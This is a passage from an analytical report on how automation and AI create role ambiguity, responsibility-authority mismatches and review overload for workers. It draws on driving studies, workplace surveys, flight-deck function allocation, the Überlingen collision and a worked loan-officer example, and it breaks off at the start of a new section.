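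Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people in a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg. Participants could drive manually, use Level 2 almost whenever they liked, or use Level 3 when the car offered it. A hidden driver in the back seat did the Level 3 driving. Some participants switched off Level 2 by accident, and some lost track of which mode the car was in, especially after leaving Level 3. The researchers distinguish mistaking the car's mode from *driver role confusion*, in which drivers are unsure of their own responsibilities. A driver may know that the car is at Level 2 without realising that she must keep supervising it.

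The road study had 16 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that having several levels caused the errors. Kim and colleagues summarise a more direct test from 2018, in which Feldhütter and colleagues found that drivers made more mode errors when Levels 2 and 3 alternated than when they had Level 2 alone.

People may become more confused about their role as a system becomes more reliable. Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, argues that drivers find it hard to recognise their role in a Level 2 car that does most of the watching itself and rarely needs their input. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier field trial in which participants wrongly inferred from a Level 2 car's good performance that they were not responsible for the driving. A loan officer who has agreed with an AI's last three hundred recommendations might likewise conclude that checking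 them is not her job.

Failures after a handover can have causes other than unclear duties. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation stopped without warning. In one drive, participants read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes forward. In the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Merat and Louw present this as an example of harm from unclear responsibilities, but the task also took people's eyes off the road, so distraction would explain the result equally well.

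### University teachers over eight weeks

The driving studies deal with confusion that lasts seconds or minutes. Tao and colleagues examined a slower process among full-time university teachers in mainland China who used or encountered generative AI at work. They asked whether teachers with less clear roles would later find their work less meaningful and identify less with their profession.

The teachers completed the same three scales at the start, after four weeks and after eight weeks, marking every item from 1 to 5:

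- *Role ambiguity*: the six ambiguity items that Rizzo, House and Lirtzman published in 1970, with new instructions to answer about university work done with generative AI.
- *Meaningful work*: ten items on whether work feels significant and purposeful and contributes to a greater good.
- *Professional identity*: 25 items on how strongly respondents identify with the values, skills and relationships of university teaching.

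Tao and colleagues recruited eligible volunteers through academic and professional networks, so the sample does not represent Chinese university teachers as a whole. Of the 1,300 people who began, 1,074 answered all three questionnaires. The researchers do not report whether the 226 who dropped out differed from those who stayed. If the most confused or discouraged teachers were more likely to drop out, the results could be biased in either direction.

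A teacher who finds her work meaningful one month will usually find it meaningful the next. The researchers therefore first predicted each outcome from earlier scores and from background facts such as age, rank, discipline and frequency of AI use. They then added the ambiguity score from the start of the study to see how much it improved the prediction.

| Outcome | Variation explained without ambiguity | With ambiguity | β for ambiguity |
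|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful work at week 4 | 60.0% | 63.1% | −0.193 |
| Professional identity at week 8 | 74.9% | 76.7% | −0.154 |

The coefficient β expresses the association in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If two teachers match on everything else in the analysis but one scored a standard deviation higher on ambiguity at the start, the model predicts she will score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on meaningful work four weeks later. Tao and colleagues describe the effects as small. Frequency of AI use showed no detectable association with either outcome, which supports their view that unclear duties and heavy use are separate matters.

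They also proposed that ambiguity weakens professional identity partly by making work less meaningful. To estimate this indirect effect, they multiplied the coefficient from ambiguity to meaningful work (−0.193) by the one from meaningful work to identity (0.219). The product, −0.042, is roughly a quarter of the total association between ambiguity and identity.

Ambiguity was measured first, but it may still not be the cause. Nobody assigned teachers to clear or unclear roles, so a third factor could affect all the measures. A teacher whose department is in upheaval might be less sure of her duties this month and less attached to her profession the next. The kind of work she does with AI could also matter. In an experiment that Tao and colleagues cite, people found a job more meaningful when they worked interactively with an AI system than when they supervised it. A supervisor's duties can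 be perfectly clear, so that difference need not come from ambiguity. All the scores are also self-reported, so a respondent's general mood could affect all of them.

The influence could also run the other way, if teachers who lose interest in their work pay less attention to what others expect of them. Tao and colleagues had the data to test this but don't report doing so. Their table of correlations allows a rough calculation that leaves out the background facts. Predicting ambiguity at week 4 from the starting scores for ambiguity and meaningful work gives meaningful work a coefficient of about −0.07. In the original direction, the coefficient for ambiguity is about −0.19. Lost interest is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though a common cause remains possible.

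### Technology employees at one point in time

Zhang and colleagues asked whether people who use more generative AI have less clear roles. They also expected a benefit, because completing an unfamiliar task with a chatbot's help may make someone more confident about taking on work beyond her job description. Psychologists call this confidence *role breadth self-efficacy*.

The researchers distributed a questionnaire by QR code at five technology firms in Tianjin and received 580 responses. They excluded 39 that were completed in under two minutes, had nearly identical answers throughout or were too incomplete, leaving 541. Six items measured ambiguity, including "I do not know exactly what is expected of me", and three measured confidence in wider tasks, such as helping to set goals. Other scales covered use of generative AI, collaboration with AI, job performance and AI literacy (the ability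 to understand, use and evaluate AI systems). Employees rated themselves on every scale.

Use of generative AI was associated with both more ambiguity and more confidence, with a coefficient of 0.347 for each. Ambiguity was associated with less collaboration with AI (−0.232), and confidence with more (0.256). Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives an indirect association between use and collaboration of about −0.08 through ambiguity and +0.09 through confidence, so the two almost cancel.

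AI literacy moderated both associations with use, which means that their strength depended on how literate employees considered themselves. The researchers compared employees one standard deviation below the average with those one standard deviation above it:

| Association with use of generative AI | Low AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | 0.558 | 0.140 |
| Confidence in wider tasks | 0.177 | 0.521 |

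Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI-literate employees can tell which tasks suit an AI system and which they should keep. That is a reasonable explanation, but the survey didn't measure how employees divided their tasks or how much they knew about AI. A generally confident person might rate her own AI literacy highly and also report little doubt about her duties.

The design provides weaker evidence of cause than the survey of teachers, because employees answered all the questions at once. Zhang and colleagues sometimes write that AI use increases ambiguity, although they acknowledge elsewhere that using one questionnaire limits causal claims. Ambiguity may also lead to AI use, for example when an employee whose manager gives vague instructions asks a chatbot what a good report looks like.

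Some details of the results are also puzzling. Use of generative AI hardly correlated with collaboration with AI (r = 0.09), although the scales cover similar behaviour, namely getting ideas from AI and involving it in problem-solving. The published percentages for age and length of service are identical in the first three categories, probably because of a copying error. The survey is a useful first indication that more ambiguity and more confidence can accompany the same technology, but the exact coefficients deserve little weight until another team repeats the study.

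### Can a general scale measure the boundary?

Both surveys measured role ambiguity with general items. Tao and colleagues argue that these items also apply to work with AI, where "authority" covers decision rights and "responsibility" covers checking and accountability. Their changed instructions should have helped, but a teacher with a vague job may give the same answers whether or not she is thinking about AI. The researchers did not ask about her work without AI, so they cannot separate ambiguity about AI from ambiguity about the job in general. The sample item from Zhang and colleagues does not mention AI. A single score also cannot show whether a person is unsure what to delegate, what to check or whose judgement prevails, which a manager would need to know to fix the problem.

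A more serious limitation is that the items measure how clear people feel their duties are, and people can feel certain and be wrong, like the drivers who concluded that they were not responsible. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* includes a check for such errors, which tests whether drivers understand that they have full responsibility at Level 2. Observers note whether a driver takes her hands off the wheel when she should not, or triggers a warning by looking away. An interviewer then asks why, and the lapse counts against the system only if the answer suggests that she misunderstood her role.

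Plum and Shi (2025) question how robust the existing assessments of drivers' mode awareness are in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with the driver's, which the definition of Level 2 supplies. There may be no correct answer at the bank, but researchers could still ask the officer, her manager and the compliance department who must check the income figure, for example. If each names a different person, the role is unclear even if all three feel certain.

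### How much should an organisation leave open?

Some ambiguity may be useful. People who are new to a technology do not yet know how best to divide the work, and rules written too early could lock in a poor division.

The interviews by Vishwarupe and colleagues give this view some support. Participants who were nervous about a teammate with unclear responsibilities still valued one for brainstorming and early design, where the output was provisional and a person would make the final judgement. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the successful Danish hospitals let clinicians test the AI system and express doubts, and did not insist on compliance. One radiology department used it as a second reader and encouraged staff to note where they disagreed with it and discuss the patterns. The article gives no figures and does not explain how the researchers judged success.

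In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, employees who reported more ambiguity also reported more confidence in taking on wider tasks (r = 0.33). AI use was correlated with both, but that would account for a correlation of only about 0.12. Perhaps a loosely defined job gives people more chances to try things. The correlation could also arise because some people tend to agree with statements, since agreeing with the sample items counts as more ambiguity on one scale and more confidence on the other.

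In the interviews and the radiology department, people were free to decide how to use the system. The designers still expected a person to be responsible for the final judgement, and the department had told its staff that the AI system was a second reader. These cases therefore support letting the loan officer experiment with a chatbot, but they give no reason to leave her unsure who must check an income figure. Neither survey can show how much freedom is best, because both teams tested only for straight-line relationships between ambiguity and other measures. If a moderate amount of ambiguity helped people learn and a large amount harmed them, their analyses would have missed it.

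## When the person answers for what the machine decides

Suppose the bank writes down that the loan officer must check each of the software's recommendations, sign the decision and answer for the loan. Her duties are now clear, but they conflict. She has to check work she did not do because she must answer for it, yet the bank bought the software so that people would spend less time on that work.

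A mismatch between authority and responsibility does not always cause trouble. Managers answer for what their staff do, and most cope. But staff can warn a manager when a task is beyond them, and they face consequences if they hide a mistake. In a 2026 talk, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett complained that most automation cannot recognise its own limits and call for help (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, 2026). She added that a pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight, however much of it is automated.

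### Eight problems with dividing the work

Pritchett, So-Young Kim, Karen Feigh and colleagues at Georgia Tech worked out a way to count such mismatches. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, gives a full account of it in the final report of a NASA project that ran from 2006 to 2010. A journal article, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), later presented the measures with the same example, an airliner's descent. Both cover eight problems that a function allocation can cause:

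- *Workload*: the person has as much to do as before, or too much at certain moments.
- *Incoherence*: the person's tasks do not add up to a sensible job.
- *Mismatches between responsibility and authority*: the person answers for functions that the machine performs.
- *Interruptions*: the machine breaks into the person's work at bad times.
- *Boundary conditions*: the machine has to work in situations that it cannot handle reliably.
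- *Limits on adaptation*: the design suits only one way of working, although people plan ahead when they have time and react to whatever is most obvious when they do not.
- *Instability*: the person cannot predict what she will have to do next.
- *Mission performance*: the person and the machine together fail to achieve their purpose.

A mismatch between who controls a task and who answers for it creates a duty to monitor. If the autopilot controls an aircraft's speed but the pilot answers for it, the pilot has to keep checking the speed and be ready to step in. Nobody else would need to watch if the same agent did both. This duty may not appear in any job description, because it comes from how the designer divided the work. In 1985, the psychologist David Woods described a worse situation that he called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the person must answer for the outcome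 but lacks the information or the means to change it.

Johnson gives the example of an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew's chart and the flight computer's database used the same one-letter code for two different waypoints. The pilots selected the wrong one, and the computer steered the aircraft into a mountain. The computer's task was to follow the route, but the pilots still had to make sure it was safe. Johnson attributes their failure to check the route to either competing tasks or misplaced trust in the automation.

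### Counting mismatches on a flight deck

The Georgia Tech method has a static measure and a dynamic measure. For the static measure, an analyst lists the functions in a job, marks who performs each one and who answers for it, and counts the functions that the machine performs but the person answers for. For the dynamic measure, the analyst simulates the work and records how many extra checks these mismatches create and how long the checks take.

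The researchers applied both measures to a simulated Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles. They divided the work into ten functions and compared four allocations. In the most automated allocation, which no airline had yet adopted, air traffic control sent its instructions straight to the flight computer.

| Allocation | The pilot's part in steering | Mismatched functions | Pilot's actions per flight | Interruptions per flight |
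|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Monitors the computer, which receives instructions and follows them | 3 | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | Receives instructions and programs the computer | 2 | 544 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | Sets vertical targets while the computer follows the horizontal route | 1 | 902 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | Sets targets for heading, altitude and speed | 0 | 773 | 1.03 |

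The three mismatches in the highly automated allocation are planning the descent, managing the waypoints and communicating with air traffic control. Mismatches can create work. For example, if the computer receives an altitude instruction directly, the pilot has to confirm the transmission, which she would not need to do if she had received the instruction herself.

The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that an autopilot can be responsible for a function. Even in the mostly manual allocation, the autopilot holds the heading, airspeed and vertical speed that the pilot selects. The researchers treated it as responsible for these three functions because regulators had certified it to perform them. But certification does not make it answerable to anyone, and the rule that Pritchett cited in her talk makes the pilot responsible for the whole flight. If the three functions count as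 mismatches, the totals become 6, 5, 4 and 3, so the order of the allocations stays the same but none is free of mismatches.

The researchers ran 360 simulated flights, some routine and others with a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route or a tailwind. They also varied how many actions the pilot could handle at once (3, 7 or 50) and how far ahead the pilot planned. The table's figures for the pilot's actions come from the flights with the limit of 50, which the pilot never reached.

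More mismatches led to more monitoring. Johnson's figures support the claim that automation changed the nature of the work, since most of the pilot's actions in the two more automated allocations were monitoring. Johnson also concludes that automation did not reduce the total workload, because the highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly. That conclusion is too strong, because the pilot performed about 30 per cent fewer actions in the highly automated allocation, and a non-significant difference does not show that two loads are equal. A significance test also has little meaning in a simulation, where the spread of results depends partly on which conditions the researchers chose to include.

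When the simulated pilot reached its limit, it mostly dropped monitoring first. This happened because the researchers gave most monitoring a lower priority than other work. No real pilots took part, so the result doesn't show how pilots behave. The assumption is plausible, though, because a missed check usually has no immediate effect, while a missed instruction from air traffic control soon does.

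A designer who minimised only mismatches could make other parts of the job worse. The two more manual allocations interrupted the pilot's checklists about five times as often. They also met fewer of the altitude and speed restrictions in a tailwind, which called for constant small corrections, although they met more of them after a late instruction to descend.

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) later varied authority and responsibility separately in a simulation of three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport and one air traffic controller. They tested 25 allocations, combining five ways of dividing the tasks between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. The total demand on each agent depended more on which tasks it was responsible for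 than on which it performed.

This result follows largely from the model's design. Whenever one agent acted and another was responsible, the responsible agent immediately performed one check. An agent therefore performed one action for each task it was responsible for, whether it did the task or checked it, so handing over a task while keeping responsibility for it did not reduce its workload. In real work, the time saved depends on how long a check takes compared with the task. Checking a figure may take seconds, but checking a judgement properly can take as long as making it.

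### The loan officer's mismatches

The same count works for the loan officer, if her signature makes her answerable for everything in the file:

| Step | Who performs it | Who answers for it | Resulting monitoring duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's income and debts from the documents | Software | Officer | Compare the figures with the documents |
| Estimate the risk | Software | Officer | Judge whether the score fits the applicant |
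| Recommend approval or refusal | Software | Officer | Check that the recommendation fits the facts and the bank's policy |
| Accept, change or reject the recommendation | Officer | Officer | None |
| Sign the decision | Officer | Officer | None |
| Explain the decision to the applicant | Officer | Officer | None |

Before the bank installed the software, the officer performed all six steps and answered for them. Now she answers for three steps that the software performs, which adds 120 checks a day to her job if she handles forty files.

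The number of mismatches depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. Someone who combined the first three steps into "assess the application" would find one mismatch instead of three. Johnson similarly notes that the absolute values of the project's coherence measure partly reflect the analyst's choices. The count is more useful for comparing arrangements described in the same steps. If the bank made its data team answerable for the income figures, the officer would have two mismatches with the same software. If the software sent out every recommendation that she failed to veto in time, she would have at least four, because the software would also make the decision.

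The count also wrongly treats all monitoring duties as equal. The officer can check an income figure against a payslip, but she cannot check the risk score this way because it comes from thousands of past loans that she has never seen. She can only judge whether the score looks reasonable, and a subtly wrong one usually will. For this step, she is close to Woods's double bind.

*Requirements for effective function allocation* adds a condition that can be easy to miss in a list of steps. Each agent must be able to perform every function it receives and to handle the whole set together, including the work of coordinating with others. The officer may be able to do any one of the three checks well, but not all three for every file.

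### Three conflicts that follow

The software has taken over three of the six steps, so the branch manager reasonably expects the officer to finish sooner. But the officer still answers for all six, so the compliance department reasonably expects her to have examined each of them. Hiring a second officer would not end this conflict. As long as the manager counts signed decisions, each officer will look better for skipping a check that leaves no record.

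Suppose the system recommends refusing a seasonal worker a loan, but the officer thinks he will repay. The bank wants consistent decisions, which favours following the system, but it also wants her independent judgement, which favours approving the loan. If she defers except when she finds an obvious mistake, her signature adds little. If she always acts on her own view, she will sometimes replace a better prediction with a worse one. Forming her own view first, as some of the Danish clinicians did, would keep her judgement independent, but she would still have to decide what to do when the system disagreed.

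*Two kinds of error with different costs.* The officer can wrongly accept a bad recommendation or wrongly override a good one. Let *p* be the probability, given what she knows, that the recommendation is wrong. If wrongly accepting costs *A* and wrongly overriding costs *B*, the expected cost of accepting is *pA* and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − *p*)*B*. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

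*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If both errors harm the bank equally, she should override the recommendation whenever the probability that it is wrong exceeds 0.5. But a wrong override may be worse for her than a wrong acceptance. She can blame the system if she accepts a bad recommendation, but if she overrides a good one, she has acted alone and may have had to write an explanation that compliance can later examine. If a wrong override is four times as bad for her as a wrong acceptance, her personal threshold is 0.8. When the probability of error is between 0.5 and 0.8, accepting the recommendation is therefore better for her but worse for the bank.

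These penalties are hypothetical, and a bank could reverse them by punishing missed errors more severely than unnecessary overrides. Experiments with mock jurors have tested whether observers judge people more harshly for departing from an AI system's advice. The officer's risk of blame also depends on which decision she overrides. If she overrides a refusal and the customer defaults, the bank sees the loss and knows who approved the loan, but if she overrides an approval, the bank never learns whether the customer would have repaid. So even an officer with no opinion about the system's accuracy has a reason to be more cautious about overriding refusals than approvals.

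### Can an AI system be a role sender?

In each of these conflicts, the opposing demands come from people, even when they reach the officer through a screen. Software can still do much of what a role sender does. It can record how often the officer overrides it, display a target and send more reminders when she falls behind. But it is doubtful whether the expectations it conveys are its own.

One way to test whether an AI system is itself a role sender is to change the organisation's policy and leave the software alone. Suppose the bank announces that recommendations are for information only and that nobody will review overrides. The officer's duty changes even though the screen looks the same, because the recommendations had force only while the bank stood behind them. By this test, the system conveys its deployer's expectations and is not itself a role sender.

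The answer is less clear when software calculates the demand. Suppose it sets a new quota for each officer every morning based on her past speed, and one officer's quota on Tuesday is 43 files. The bank requires her to meet the quota, but nobody there chose the number, and perhaps nobody could explain it. She cannot negotiate with the software, so she has to find someone with the power to change the quota, and that person may not even know what it is.

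Calling the software a role sender would describe how the pressure feels to the officer, but it would also hide who can withdraw the demand. An organisation trying to reduce role conflict would find it more useful to trace each instruction on the screen to a person who can change it. If there is no such person, the officer cannot negotiate the demand.

### The collision over Überlingen

In one accident, a person and a machine gave a flight crew opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Zurich controller for the Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for keeping them apart. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual collision warning on his radar, and faulty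 telephone lines were complicating his work with a third aircraft.

Both aircraft had TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system that uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to predict a collision. It is older, rule-based automation, not AI in the current sense. When two aircraft both have the system, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

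The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated his own. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided a little over half a minute after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people aboard died.

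In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau named two immediate causes: the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The bureau also found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as a primary means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but other guidance forbade manoeuvres in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. Seventeen months before the accident, a Japan Airlines crew had also followed a controller while the crew of another Japan Airlines aircraft followed TCAS, and the two aircraft narrowly avoided a collision.

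In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. Under the organisation's procedures, once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Controllers are therefore not responsible for separation they have no authority to maintain. The pilots remain responsible for their flight.

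The accident also bears on whether a machine can be a role sender, because regulators rather than TCAS decided what the crew should do. TCAS gave crews the same instruction to climb before and after the rule change, but only the new rule made clear that this instruction outranked the controller's.

The rule is justified because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, so it protects them fully only if both crews comply. It also reacts faster than a controller can, and the crew have only seconds to respond. The loan officer's decision, by contrast, does not have to match another officer's, she can wait until tomorrow, and she may know something about the applicant that the software does not. Requiring her always to follow the software would remove the conflict between its recommendations and her judgement, but it would also remove the reason for her review.

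Precedence would not have dealt with everything that went wrong that night either. Skyguide had tolerated leaving one controller on duty at quiet times, and the maintenance work removed some of the controller's usual help. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. The controller had died in 2004, so the verdict does not show how the court would have judged him.

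### Clinicians who stay accountable

Radiologists resemble the loan officer more than the pilots do. They use software that interprets information, have minutes rather than seconds for each case, and sign the report. They also have more contact with AI than most doctors do. Can and Nawabi (2026) write in *Between automation and alienation* that about 80 per cent of the AI-enabled medical devices cleared by US regulators as of late 2025 were for radiology.

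Can and Nawabi, both radiologists, describe such a mismatch without using the term. In their account, radiologists may remain accountable for outcomes while having little influence over the pace of their work, the standards they are judged by or how their hospital introduces AI. Managers may raise targets when the software saves time. Radiologists may then have to interpret more scans and also check the software's output, without the easier periods that used to let them recover. They may start to practise defensively if nobody has settled who answers for an AI system's mistakes, and may feel distress when the hospital's demands conflict with their professional values.

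*Between automation and alienation* is a commentary that presents arguments without new data. Its main evidence on well-being is a survey of radiologists in China by Fang and colleagues (2025). Radiologists who used AI more often also reported more burnout, especially if they had a heavy workload and a low acceptance of AI. The pattern fits the argument, but burnout is not the same as role conflict, and overstretched departments may be quicker to adopt AI.

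The evidence for a benefit is no stronger. Can and Nawabi write that AI has reduced workload in mammography without harming diagnosis, provided that the time saved gives radiologists real relief. The 2018 study they cite for this tests the accuracy of a lesion-detection algorithm, not its effect on radiologists' workload.

Researchers could test this directly by asking radiologists the standard questions about role conflict before and after their hospital introduced an AI system, and comparing their answers with those of radiologists at a hospital that had not introduced one. They would also record who decides the pace of work and who answers for missed findings. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether AI adds to the conflict between speed and care or is introduced in departments where that conflict is already severe.

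Can and Nawabi want radiologists to help choose AI systems and design the workflow around them. The best support for this is Jackson's field experiment on nursing staff's participation in decisions, which did not involve AI. Participation might help radiologists secure realistic targets or a say in which findings the software flags. But they would still sign the report, so they would still have to check the software's work.

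## When there is more to review than time allows

The time needed to check an AI system's work depends on how much the system produces and how long each check takes. An organisation that knows both numbers can calculate the shortfall in review time before it installs the system. This makes role overload (too many duties for the time available) easier to predict than role conflict or role ambiguity.

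### What fits into a day

Suppose a colleague of the loan officer reviews credit-card applications, and a proper check takes him four minutes. He checks the income and debts that the software extracted against the documents, then judges whether the recommendation fits them. Each day he has 420 minutes after breaks and meetings, and the software sends him 240 applications.

- Checking them all would take 240 × 4 = 960 minutes.
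- He has 420 ÷ 240 = 1.75 minutes for each one.
- He can fully check 420 ÷ 4 = 105 of them.

The bank would need about 2.3 reviewers to check everything. With only one, 135 applications a day go unchecked. If those applications wait, the backlog reaches 675 after a five-day week, more than six days' work for one reviewer. If they cannot wait, the reviewer has to shorten his checks or sign applications he has not examined.

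The figure of 105 is optimistic, because it assumes that a check takes four minutes even when he finds something wrong. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong and sorting it out takes 20 minutes, the average rises to 4.8 minutes and he gets through only 87 files. With a less accurate system, he would have time to check fewer.

### Sampling and triage

The reviewer could spend 1.75 minutes on every file, or check some files properly and pass the rest. Which is better depends on how quickly the reviewer can find errors. If most errors are obvious in the first minute, a quick look at every file will find more of them. If finding an error means opening the payslip and adding up figures, the reviewer may find almost nothing in 1.75 minutes, and 105 full checks are better.

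If he checks only some files, he can pick them at random (sampling) or start with those that look most likely to be wrong (triage). Suppose 12 of the 240 recommendations are wrong, a full check always finds the error, and corrections take no extra time. For triage, the software flags 60 files as doubtful. He checks those in 240 minutes and uses the remaining 180 minutes to check 45 of the other 180 files at random.

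| How he chooses 105 files | Errors in the flagged files | Errors he finds on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 5.25 of 12 |
| Triage with good flags | 9 | 9.75 of 12 |
| Triage with flags no better than chance | 3 | 5.25 of 12 |
| Triage with misleading flags | 1 | 3.75 of 12 |

Good flags nearly double the number of errors he finds in the same time. Flags may mislead him if the software chooses the files with the lowest confidence scores, because it can also be wrong about files with high scores, such as one containing a forged payslip that looks normal. The 45 random checks help protect the bank by showing whether there are errors in files the software did not flag.

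Random checks are much better at finding a repeated fault than an isolated one. If all 12 errors have the same cause, such as a new payslip layout that the software misreads, a random sample of 105 files will almost certainly include at least one of them. A reviewer who recognises the cause can then search for the others. If only one recommendation is wrong, the sample has a 44 per cent chance of including it.

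Neither method ends the overload by itself, because he still signs 240 decisions and has examined 105. The bank could end it by stating that he answers only for the files he checks, but just as many errors would get through. Role overload depends on what the organisation expects of the person, so it can disappear even if the decisions don't improve.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

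Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define *fan-out* as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and *interaction effort*, which is roughly how long the person needs to get it going again.

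fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction effort) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 12 minutes and each intervention takes three, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can manage, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. While one robot works alone, the operator has time to spend three minutes on each of the other four. The same calculation could apply to a software developer with several AI agents that each work for a while and then need an instruction.

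Measured values are often lower than five. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. By the formula, each robot took up about 60 per cent of the operator's time without planning and 43 per cent with it. Fan-out also varies with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood with simulated robots, in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

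In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood explain why predictions can be too high. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress on its own. Real users left the robots alone for less time than that because they redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they often did not trust the robots to solve small problems.

Each intervention also takes longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into four parts: working out which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two parts take longer as the number of robots increases. If this adds one minute to the three-minute intervention in the example, the fan-out falls from five to four.

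The formula also leaves out waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added three kinds of waiting to the calculation of how many uncrewed aircraft one operator can manage. As summarised in course slides of the same title (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), an aircraft waits while the operator solves its problem, while she is busy with other aircraft, and while she has yet to respond to its new situation. In a simulation, including these waits reduced predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36 per cent when the system was highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions.

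Robots wait longer when several need help at once. Five robots that need help at evenly spaced times fit exactly into the operator's 15-minute cycle. If all five stop at once, the second waits three minutes and the fifth waits 12, and together they lose 30 minutes of work. The average neglect time and intervention time could be the same in both cases, so the formula would give the same answer.

A more basic limit of the formula for someone reviewing an AI system's output is that it can never give a result below one, because a robot that needs help stops and waits. The bank's software keeps producing recommendations whether or not anyone has checked the last one. It creates 960 minutes of checking a day for a reviewer who has 420, so he can supervise less than half of one system. Unchecked recommendations are also harder to notice than stopped robots, because they look the same as checked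 ones.

### An experiment in which AI reduced overload

AI can also save its users a lot of work. Maisch, Bipp and Walczok (2026), in *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, tested this with 505 German workers, most in office jobs. They randomly assigned participants to work without aids, use ChatGPT, or choose whether to use it.

Every participant did two simulated human-resources tasks. In the first, they designed a job by adding four duties from a list of 11 to the four it already had. Decision performance was the number of added duties that were "enriching", meaning that they made the job more motivating. In the second task, participants wrote an advertisement for the job. Afterwards they rated the work from 1 to 5 on several scales, including three items on role overload, such as "I had too much work to do".

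| Average result | No language model | Told to use one | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role overload (1–5) | 2.36 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Freedom to make decisions (1–5) | 3.45 | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Information to process (1–5) | 2.67 | 2.28 | 2.47 |
| Enriching duties chosen (0–4) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 2.68 |

Both groups with access to ChatGPT felt clearly less overloaded than the group without it. But people told to use it felt less free to decide, and they chose about 0.5 fewer enriching duties on average. The group that could choose whether to use it showed neither effect, and its overload score did not differ significantly from that of the group told to use it. Being told to use ChatGPT reduced the sense of freedom most among people who said autonomy at work was important to them.

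Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a survey, but the final groups were not purely random, because Maisch and colleagues excluded 30 people who used a language model when told not to and 17 who failed to use one when told to. They also do not report how many people in the choice group used ChatGPT, or for which task. Perhaps many designed the job themselves and had ChatGPT write only the advertisement, which would explain why their decisions were as good as those of people who worked without it. The version of ChatGPT was also a small model, and a more capable one might have chosen better duties.

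We can't infer from these results whether the credit-card reviewer's job will get easier. The participants had two tasks and received no more when they finished, so they kept any time that ChatGPT saved. Even the group without ChatGPT scored below the middle of the overload scale. Participants were also producing their own work, and those with ChatGPT could decide how closely to read its output. Nobody would hold them to account for a poor advertisement. The reviewer has to examine and answer for work he did not produce, and a faster system sends him more of it.

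Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe how generative AI can save writers time while adding to reviewers' work. They held a panel discussion with people from industry, and report that the writer of a document used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the expert reviewer 20 per cent, but that generative AI has roughly reversed those shares. A writer who knows little about a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting it. Some reviewers "let it go" because they cannot keep up.

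The percentages are impressions from a commentary, but they can illustrate how AI might change a reviewer's workload. Suppose a report used to take ten hours, eight for the author and two for the reviewer. If AI halves the total and the shares reverse, the author needs one hour and the reviewer four. The organisation saves five hours per report, but the reviewer's work doubles. To keep the reviewer's time at two hours, the total would have to fall by three-quarters, to two and a half hours. Even then, the reviewer's load would rise if authors used the time they saved to write more reports.

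### A company that doubled its output

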